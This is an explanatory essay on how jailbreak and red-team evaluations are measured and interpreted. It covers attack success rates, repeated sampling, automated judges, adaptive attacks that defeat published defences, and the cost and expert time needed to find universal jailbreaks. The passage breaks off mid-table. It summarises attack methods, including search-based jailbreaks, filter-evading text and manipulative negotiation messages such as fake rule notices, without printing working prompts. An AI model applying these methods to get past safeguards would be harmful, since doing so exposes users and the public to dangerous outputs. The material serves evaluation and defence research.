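Researchers can give an attacker something to gain, instead of a biography, and let it work out its own strategy. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026; not the Wang who studied bug bounties) did this with four economic games: splitting a sum of money, bidding in an auction, agreeing on a price and paying for a shared project. Each game pitted an AI agent against an opponent that could send it messages. A program tried variations on the opponent's instructions, measured the average profit from each and kept the most profitable ones.

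In one game, two players divided 100 units. Each had costs of 30, so an agreement left 40 units of profit to share, and either player could walk away without a loss. Against the model GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent's average profit rose from 20.5 units before training to 65 afterwards. GPT-OSS-120B therefore lost 25 units on average, when it could have lost nothing by refusing. Training also raised opponents' profits against the other five models, by between 19 and 43 units.

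Wang and colleagues report that the opponents relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency, invented rules and plausible excuses, rather than messages that look like jailbreaks. Many messages that use these tactics might pass a filter for forbidden content. This suggests that an attacker's goal shapes its strategy, and that a test that rewards only forbidden outputs could miss the ways someone would cheat an AI agent out of money.

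The evidence for "mainly" is limited, however. The researchers grouped the messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups, but their main results don't give the share of messages in each group. The line between bargaining and prompt injection is also blurry here. The researchers describe one of their four examples as a prompt injection, but in others the opponent pretends to pass on official notices about the rules. A stricter analyst might count those as prompt injections too, since they try to make the agent disregard what its user wanted.

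The opponents didn't have to resemble people to be useful. The researchers had each target model summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, then added those rules to its instructions. In the game of dividing 100 units, all six models went from losing money on average to making some against the same opponents. Early results with newly trained opponents were also good in most cases, though some models needed more rounds of training.

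Fraudsters also want money, so profit is a more realistic aim than getting a chatbot to say something rude. But no people played the attacker in these games, so nobody knows whether human attackers would have chosen the same tactics. The program could also replay a game against the same target many times and see its exact profit after each attempt. A fraudster who gets one chance at a deal, and may lose the customer by overreaching, might well choose more cautious tactics.

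## What does an attack success rate say about real attackers?

A company that reports an attack success rate of 5% has learned how often its own test attacks worked. It needs further assumptions to conclude that real attackers would succeed 5% of the time, or that its model is safer than a rival model with a rate of 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate with the result of a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the old one survive for three years. Doctors treat these figures as estimates for a wider population of patients, and an attack success rate is likewise an estimate for a wider population of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate estimates its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Jailbreak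 researchers often compare rates that estimate different quantities, a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

### 392 tries against one

One of their examples comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation exploitation, their own method, varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses a computer search to find a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

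However, they collected eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. For GCG, they collected only one reply per request, at the end of its search. If a request has only a 1% chance of working on each try, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The extra tries alone could therefore produce a large difference in success rate.

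Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by collecting 49 replies to each request under every setting. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. When they counted a request as broken if any of the 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose with randomness. More random settings made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance from almost zero to a small one for others, and a small chance was enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

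Repeating a request unchanged may even rival elaborate jailbreaks. The researchers sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

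The goals in a test can also make a comparison meaningless. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A model that answers such questions could get a high attack success rate without being unsafe, and nobody needs a jailbreak to ask them. If one company tests its model on these requests and another on requests for malware, readers can learn very little from the two rates about which model is safer.

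### What an average hides about persistence

If each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

An average success rate per try doesn't determine how many goals an attacker will achieve by trying repeatedly, because some goals may be harder than others. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per try, 100 independent tries at each will achieve about 63% of them ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). If 10% of goals have a 10% chance per try and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries at each goal will achieve only about 10% of them, and further tries will add almost nothing.

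Real goals probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to represent how the chance of success varies from goal to goal. The last column of the table uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, which makes most goals nearly impossible and a few fairly easy. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

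| Tries per goal | Every goal yields 1% of the time | 10% of goals yield 10% of the time, the rest never | Chances follow the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 37% |

A developer that has tried each goal once can't tell which column describes its model, because all three start at 1%. It would have to try each goal many times and report how the successes were spread across goals. Even then, the formula would apply only roughly to people, because people learn from refusals.

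Someone who wants a single answer needs only one success, but a criminal who sells access to a jailbroken model needs the jailbreak to work nearly every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a goal as achieved only if every try succeeds. If a jailbreak works half the time, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%.

### When the judge is wrong

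Most researchers use automated judges, which make mistakes. Suppose that a share $a$ of attacks really succeed, and that the judge detects a share $d$ of the successes but also wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures. On average, the reported rate will be

$$d\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and a judge labels 80% of the replies from each model correctly. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. A researcher who knew the judge's error rates on the second model could recover the true rate as $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.50$. But researchers rarely measure a judge's errors separately for each model.

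Using a different judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Repeated tries greatly increase the effect of a judge's false positives. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its replies as harmful, then 100 tries per goal will appear to succeed on 63% of goals, by the same calculation as before and assuming the judge's errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges greatly overstated attack success, especially for attacks based on repeated sampling.

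*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates for unchanged requests that were sent many times. The rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. More than half of the apparent successes may therefore have been spurious, though 42% is still high for undisguised requests.

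Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) added harmless framing around harmful text in 596 answers that people had already labelled. General-purpose language models changed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, while a classifier trained for the task did so at most 6.7% of the time. Much of the effect on the general-purpose models came from a single sentence of refusal at the start. An attacker will ignore a refusal that is followed by working instructions, so a language-model judge could understate what attackers get from such replies.

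### How much a clean result can prove

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research lab, calculates how far such a result should change anyone's mind. The paper defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses on a fixed testing budget.

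Suppose a model produces something harmful in 1% of test prompts, or in 0.5% if a safety improvement has worked. A developer tries 520 prompts, the number in the popular benchmark AdvBench, and gets no harmful output. The probability of this is $0.99^{520}$, or 0.5%, at the higher rate and $0.995^{520}$, or 7.4%, at the lower rate. The clean result is about 14 times as likely if the improvement has worked, so someone who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 7%.

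If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result has a probability of 59% or 77%. The person who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a probability of 44%, so the test has taught them very little. In general, if the higher rate is $p$ and the lower rate is half of that, a clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

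| Harm rate if the improvement failed | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing at that rate | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. Even 100,000 prompts would not be enough for a tenfold shift if the harm were rarer than about 1 in 22,000. For such rare harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

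Kaur also argues that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens at harm rates above about 0.13%. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread. At a harm rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful outputs, so finding only one is also evidence that the model is safer, as Kaur acknowledges. A single failure counts against the model and is still weaker evidence than a clean result only when the harm rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

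The basic mathematics dates from 1983 and is easy to check, so the author's employer matters little here. The assumptions deserve more scrutiny. Kaur takes the harm rates as given and assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent prompts. Benchmark prompts often come from shared templates, so their results may not be independent. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give only about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

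Kaur counts each campaign by an adaptive attacker as one trial, even if the attacker is an expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply. One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that the model is safe if similar campaigns usually break unsafe models and rarely break safe ones. For example, if campaigns succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, failure is nine times as likely against a safe model. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to make a red team's failures informative.

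We also can't infer anything about real attackers from a clean result unless the test resembles what they do. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 queries from users of public chatbots. This is unsurprising, since ordinary users rarely attempt attacks. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

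### Automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco, head of the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), describes a much larger test of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An uncensored language model wrote attacks for 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to copyright. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, which counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies judged the reply harmful.

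| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: tries several prompts and develops the most promising | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Refinement: rewrites a prompt after each refusal | 7.7% (partial run) | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
| Persuasion: rewrites the request once, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-plays | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
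| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Franco has revised these figures. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), which announced the original report of 15 June, gives top rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5, with 1,620 and 702 confirmed successes. The original report used three judges and required two votes, but one judge had approved nearly every case it judged. Under the new panel, the confirmed successes fell to 1,315 and 620. The revised conclusion still reports that Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts using the attack that worked best against it, which matches the old rate rather than the new one.

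The rates still depend heavily on the voting rule. For tree search and persuasion together, Opus 4.8's rate would be 10.4% if one vote were enough and 1.4% if the judges had to be unanimous. Fable 5 ranks safest under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places if one or two votes are enough. Google's Gemini judge approved only 20% of the flagged attacks, while the others approved 58% to 67%, so the unanimous figure largely reflects Gemini's votes. Franco reports no large human audit of the overall rates, and the panel could not recover successes the scoring model had missed.

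An "attempt" also means something different in each row. A refinement attempt could use up to 96 prompts, while a persuasion attempt used one. For the fixed disguises, Franco counted each of six disguises as a separate attempt on the same request. Even if every success had been on a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 80 of the 7,826 requests on Opus 4.8, or 1.0%. Adaptive attacks therefore still work better than fixed disguises when successes are counted per request.

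Fable 5 returned a reply in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes from declining to reply. This distinction may help a developer understand its model, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so the rates in the table better describe what attackers obtained.

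The apparent weakness of Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Franco attacked it months later with a newer attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers succeed more often, so the new attacker could explain some of the rise from 0.4% to 7.6% under persuasion. It is unlikely to explain all of it, but only a rerun of Fable 5 with the new attacker could show how much.

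Successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two rounds. This fits the idea that a few requests are easy and most are very hard. If so, running the same program for longer would add few successes. A person who switched to a completely different strategy might still do better.

### What the rates imply about people

Franco's study had no human attackers. It shows that someone who can run these programs and pay for access to the models could obtain some harmful outputs without being an expert jailbreaker, but not how many people would do so or how often somebody typing into a chat window would succeed. The persuasion rates may be closer to a chat user's experience because each attack sends only one prompt, but a language model wrote those prompts too.

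The goals also differ from those of any particular group of attackers. The size of each of Franco's categories reflects the harms people have documented, not how often attackers pursue them. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5. For someone interested only in hacking, the success rates against the two models therefore differ by a factor of 19, compared with 1.7 overall.

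Some subcategories are also too small to show that a model is safe. The smallest had 28 requests. If an attack failed on all 28, the true success rate could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence, even if the requests were independent.

Franco warns that with millions of interactions a day, success rates of this size would mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. The number would depend on how many interactions are attacks, because the rates apply only to those. At Opus 4.8's combined rate of 5.8%, we would expect about 58,000 harmful outputs from a million daily conversations if all of them were attacks of this kind, and about six if one in 10,000 were (an invented share).

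People who attack the public product also face defences that the test didn't reproduce. Anthropic says it protects Fable 5 with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, limits on access, and monitoring after the fact. Franco expects such protections to reduce success in practice.

Finally, judges can rate an output as harmful even if it is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that doesn't use success rates. It rates how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that revealed the serious software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been rated severe. One that revealed it today would score zero, the lowest rating, because every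 scanner detects the flaw and the jailbreak would add nothing to existing tools. Anthropic has an interest in how people rate jailbreaks of its own models, but the example shows how much the usefulness of the same output can vary between attackers.

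## How should an evaluation represent realistic attackers?

An evaluator has to decide which attackers a test should represent. Some researchers limit the test to attacks that real people would plausibly write and have the resources to carry out. Others want to test against the strongest attacker anyone can build, because real attackers adapt and share what works.

### Plausible attackers

Simulated attackers with no limits do things that hardly any real attacker does. A computer search can find a string of characters that jailbreaks a model, but the string may be gibberish that nobody would type into a chat window and that a simple filter could block. Working on such strings leaves a company less time for the role-plays its users try every day. Ranking attacks by success alone is also unfair if one uses a thousand times as much computing power as another.

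*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a talk at a 2024 workshop, proposed requiring attacks to resemble ordinary text and limiting the computing power they could use. Under these limits, even the best attacks rarely exceeded a 40% success rate against safety-trained models. The researchers concluded that chatbots were less vulnerable than people had believed.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give the full version of this work, which they revised in 2025. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. They then scored every stretch of eight tokens, $w_1$ to $w_8$, by its perplexity:

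$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Here $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is how often $w_n$ directly follows $w_{n-1}$ in those texts. If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 1,000. An attack was allowed only if its perplexity was below 38,276, a lenient cutoff that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

The filter blocked nearly all attacks from the two most successful search methods. Boreiko and colleagues then rewrote both methods to produce text that passes it. The better one succeeded on 82% of 300 harmful requests, averaged over ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. The 82% is about double the 40% in the 2024 talk, although the attacker still had to write ordinary-looking text. At least part of the rise seems to come from better attacks, because the researchers say that their first adaptations were weaker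 and that they consulted the method's inventors before settling on the final one.

The filter can also pass text that no person would write. The winning method swaps tokens at random and keeps the swaps that help, which nobody would do by hand. Methods designed to produce readable prompts averaged only 10% to 19%. Some human-written text is blocked as well. When the researchers translated plain harmful requests into other languages, the filter blocked 69% of the Finnish requests, 29% of the German ones and none of the Chinese ones. The filter is therefore a better model of a low-compute defence than of human attackers.

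### The strongest attacker

Evaluators can't assume that attackers will keep using the same methods when they face a new defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One of the defences marks the text that the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these two, a standard list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that searched for attacks succeeded more than 95%.

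Another defence relied on keeping a prompt hidden from the attacker. The program beat it 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it a description of how the defence worked. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but the defence would still have failed most of the time.

Fixed lists of past attacks leave out attacks tailored to a new defence. Also, when a company fixes a popular weakness, attackers switch to another, which is sometimes worse, as in the earlier example of two hypothetical models.

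Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. If nearly all of a company's attackers are like that, a filter that fails against every expert could still prevent most misuse, at least until an expert publishes a way around it.

### A thousand people with one attempt each

The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose that 1,000 people each make one attempt to jailbreak a model, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one person succeeds is

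$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%.$$

If 1,000 people attack a model and each has a 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly break it, and on average ten will, even though an evaluator who measured that 1% rate might call the model robust. If one of them posts a method that works for everyone, the other 990 can use it until the developer blocks it, as some Tensor Trust players reused attacks that had beaten them.

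The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so one person's failure is no evidence about the next person's chances. People who copy their prompts from the same forum break this assumption. The table shows how much shared prompts change the result. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every row, but in the last two rows a prompt works either for everyone who uses it or for no one.

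| What the 1,000 people do | Chance that anyone succeeds | Average number who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Each writes their own prompt, independently | 99.996% | 10 |
| They share ten prompts, with 100 people using each | 9.6% | 10 |
| They all use the same prompt | 1% | 10 |

Real attackers probably fall between the first two rows. The novices in Yu and colleagues' study tried more varied prompts than the experts, so a group of inventive beginners could be more likely to find a new weakness than the same number of people who know the standard tricks.

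Suppose a developer wants the chance that anyone succeeds to stay below 5%. If attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, each attempt must have a chance of success below about 1 in 19,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the developer would have to observe about 58,000 independent attempts with no successes. Recruiting that many representative people is hardly practical, so for an outcome that must never happen, a developer can learn more from a few very strong attackers.

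### Two kinds of decision

Suppose a company wants to know how many scam emails its chatbot will write next month, and whether a new filter would reduce the number. The answer depends on what most attackers do. If the test leaves out one brilliant attacker, the estimate will be slightly too low. Testing with the strongest possible attacker would be of little use, because that attacker would probably succeed with or without the filter.

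If the company instead fears that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single success might be too many. A low average success rate across typical attackers would then be falsely reassuring, because most of them have neither the wish nor the skill to make such a weapon. The company needs to know whether anybody could get that help, and should assume that the attacker has read about its defences.

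It seems that every model can be broken. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies of AISI says that his team has broken every system it has tested. If every model fails a test, people can't use the result to choose between models, and developers can't use it to check whether their safeguards have improved. Since their models will fail eventually, it is more useful for developers to measure how much money or how many hours it takes to break them.

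### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, which published Davies's talk, measures difficulty in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which fit together in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. In July 2026 they tested these on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (They had run the Gemini tests about two weeks before the others.)

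The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks, with 72 requests in each field. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

The simplest way to price a universal jailbreak is to divide the total spent on random combinations by the number found. This gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten successes may be variations on a single idea, so Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker should expect to spend before finding the first.

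Their attacker is careful with money. He takes the combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If it fails on more than half of them, he throws it away. Otherwise he makes 95 more tries to confirm that it is reliable, and he stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is roughly

$$C = c \times (8 + 95s) \times \frac{1}{u} \times r,$$

where $c$ is the average price of one try, $s$ is the share of combinations that survive the eight-request screening, and $u$ is the share that pass both stages. The factor $r$ corrects for near-copies. It is 1 if the working combinations are all different and larger if they resemble one another, because an attacker who draws at random takes longer to stumble on one cluster of similar jailbreaks than on the same number scattered around.

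For example, suppose a try costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations survive the screening, 2% pass both stages, and $r$ is 1. On average, the attacker then makes 17.5 tries per combination, which cost $1.75, and goes through 50 combinations, so he should expect to spend $87.50. If he skipped the screening and made all 103 tries on every combination, he would expect to spend $515.

| Field | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
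|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was "above $14,200" in every field, because none of the tested combinations was universal. With no successes, $u$ would be estimated as zero and the cost as infinite, so Timm and colleagues use a standard statistical rule to calculate a minimum cost instead. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share that works could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An attacker would then have to test at least 333 combinations on average, and the minimum expected cost is the price of testing that many.

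This figure is a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will get lucky and pay less. If the expected cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would finish for $1,500 or less.

The figure is also the same for all four models, with or without screening, even though the price of an attempt presumably differs between companies and screening saves a lot of money in the rest of the table. The figure looks more like the limit of what this test could detect than the price of breaking any particular model.

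The minimum also applies only to an attacker who chooses from this collection of fixed combinations. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, although they expect these to be especially effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but the leaderboard doesn't include its cost.

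### Costs and skills the price leaves out

The prices cover little more than the fees for querying the models. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the necessary tools, including the building blocks, the program that combines them, a good set of test requests and an automated judge. They note that for anyone without these tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but don't show what an attack would actually cost.

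An attacker also has to know whether an answer is right. The leaderboard's judges check that an answer is specific and relevant, but not that it is accurate. A trained chemist could spot a mistake in a recipe, while a beginner might have to buy the materials and try the recipe to find out.

The consequences of losing accounts are also missing. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes stricter treatment for accounts it considers higher-risk and a search for misuse after the fact. Screening 333 combinations takes more than 2,600 requests for help with weapons or hacking, which a company might well notice. If it did, the attacker would need new accounts and perhaps legal help.

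All of these would make an attack more expensive, but skill would make it cheaper. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the red-teamer's 500 combinations were universal (77%), compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6.3%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 (46%) and 18 (1.8%) were. The red-teamer's choices were 12 to 26 times as likely to work, so someone with similar experience would need to try far fewer combinations before succeeding. The leaderboard doesn't include a price for that person's time or years of training. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, all 500 of the red-teamer's combinations failed.

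Attackers who used no technique got harmful answers to very few requests. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures. The typical price of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to $3,300 depending on the number of screening tries, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break and Gemini was always the second cheapest.

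### How many hours experts need

AISI measures difficulty by how long its own experts take to break a model. Davies says in his talk that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Both probably describe the same comparison, since 7 hours is 42 times 10 minutes.

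The time also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This difference probably reflects where developers have put the most work, and a single number for each model would hide it.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, gives a more recent figure of about six hours for Davies and his team to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Finding a universal jailbreak, which would work on most hacking requests, may take longer than getting some tips.

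The time one team took to break a model is also weak evidence about the average time. If a team has the same chance of breaking the model in every hour of work, a single success after six hours gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 237 hours for the average. Reporting the times of several teams, including those that gave up, would narrow this range considerably.

AISI's experts aren't typical outsiders. In an account of earlier joint work on its biological safeguards, OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some of its enforcement during testing. An outsider would have none of these advantages and might need much longer to find a jailbreak. But a thousand hobbyists who each spend four hours trying put in 4,000 hours in total, which is probably more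 than a security institute can spend on an evaluation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures robustness by attempts instead of hours. It describes tests of OpenAI's most capable model against automated attackers that read each reply and adapt. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's $n$ allowed attempts. This measure shows how quickly protection declines as attackers persist. OpenAI kept these attackers out of the model's training, so the model couldn't simply have learned their methods.

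OpenAI's simpler figures need more caution. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains in the system card that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attackers told to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. If both figures come from such prompts, part of the difference is due to how OpenAI chose the prompts.

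### A test for the library's chatbot

Most evaluators face both kinds of decision at once. Suppose the library's chatbot can now look up readers' accounts so that it can renew loans on request. It must still keep the endings of novels secret and must never reveal another reader's address. The library wants to know roughly how many endings the chatbot will reveal in a year, and whether anyone could obtain an address from it.

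The evaluator begins by describing the attackers. All the figures for this chatbot are invented.

| Group | Goal | Access | Budget | Would another chatbot do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious readers | One ending | Chat window | Three messages | Yes |
| Hobbyists | A screenshot of a broken rule | Chat window, prompts from forums | An afternoon, about 40 messages | Often |
| Local authors | A recommendation for their own book | Their own reviews | Two edits, without seeing the result | No |
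| Data thieves | Readers' addresses | Several accounts, an automated attacker | A week and $500 | No |

Inie and colleagues' interviews and the misuse reports from AI companies are good evidence for separating the groups. The budgets are guesses, except for the hobbyists' afternoon, which matches what many interviewees said. The library could replace some of the guesses with data from its own logs.

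To represent the curious readers and hobbyists, the evaluator sorts a sample of logged attempts, including failed ones, by strategy. This shows how often people now use each strategy. If the chatbot is too new to have logs, the evaluator could borrow figures from the students in Rome, though people might choose differently with a different task and model.

The evaluator then builds a hostile mix, which assumes that attackers have found out what works. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to simulate this, using an attacker with no expertise, only a list of 70 known jailbreaks. A learning algorithm first chooses among them with equal probability, then becomes more likely to choose a jailbreak each time it works. The result resembles quantal response, except that this attacker has to discover which options are better. The simulated attacker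 reached success rates as high as 97%, averaged over 15 open-weight models.

That attacker is a very patient beginner. The researchers set aside 9,036 harmful requests for it to learn from. Learning from that many might be feasible on a private computer but would probably get someone banned from a commercial service. To represent the hobbyists, the evaluator should allow far fewer attempts, or start the algorithm with knowledge that forum users have already shared. Testing with two mixes is a proposal based on evidence that attackers copy successes and switch to other methods in response to repairs.

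Each simulated attacker continues until it succeeds or reaches a stopping point, which the evaluator samples from the lengths of real conversations. The test should include both attackers who give up after two refusals and attackers who send 40 messages, in realistic proportions.

A simulated reader who wants an ending can also leave for the bookshop's chatbot. The evaluator records both whether the reader got the ending and whether it came from the library, because a new safeguard might only send readers to the bookshop. This step is also a proposal, and evaluators would need new experiments to estimate the chance that a reader leaves after each refusal.

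The simulated attackers need to be checked against real people, because similar totals can come from different failures, as Pfründer and colleagues found. The evaluator could invite 60 library users to try to extract an ending, pay them a small amount for taking part, and let them stop whenever they like. Professional red-teamers could play the data thieves on a copy of the system that contains only invented readers.

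The evaluator fits the simulation to data from half of the participants and then checks whether it predicts what the other half do. The simulation should match the share of people who try each strategy, how often each strategy works and when people stop. Evaluators already base some tests on people's behaviour. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark based on how real users question a system to find out whether it is an AI. But nobody seems to have made the full comparison between simulated and real jailbreakers.

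Sixty people are enough to correct large errors but not to find rare strategies. If half of all readers use role-play, the trial will usually estimate that share to within 13 percentage points. But if 2% of readers use an unusual trick, there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 will try it. Missing such a trick matters little for endings, but for addresses the evaluator should follow Nasr and colleagues' advice to tell the red-teamers exactly how the defences work, and give them as much time as the library can allow.

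Suppose the test produces the following success rates per person, and the library has estimated how many people of each kind it will face in a year. Where a slash separates two numbers, the first is for the current mix of strategies and the second is for the hostile mix.

| Group | People a year | Chance that one person succeeds | Expected number who succeed | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
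| Curious readers | 2,000 | 10% / 30% | 200 / 600 | Nearly 100% / nearly 100% |
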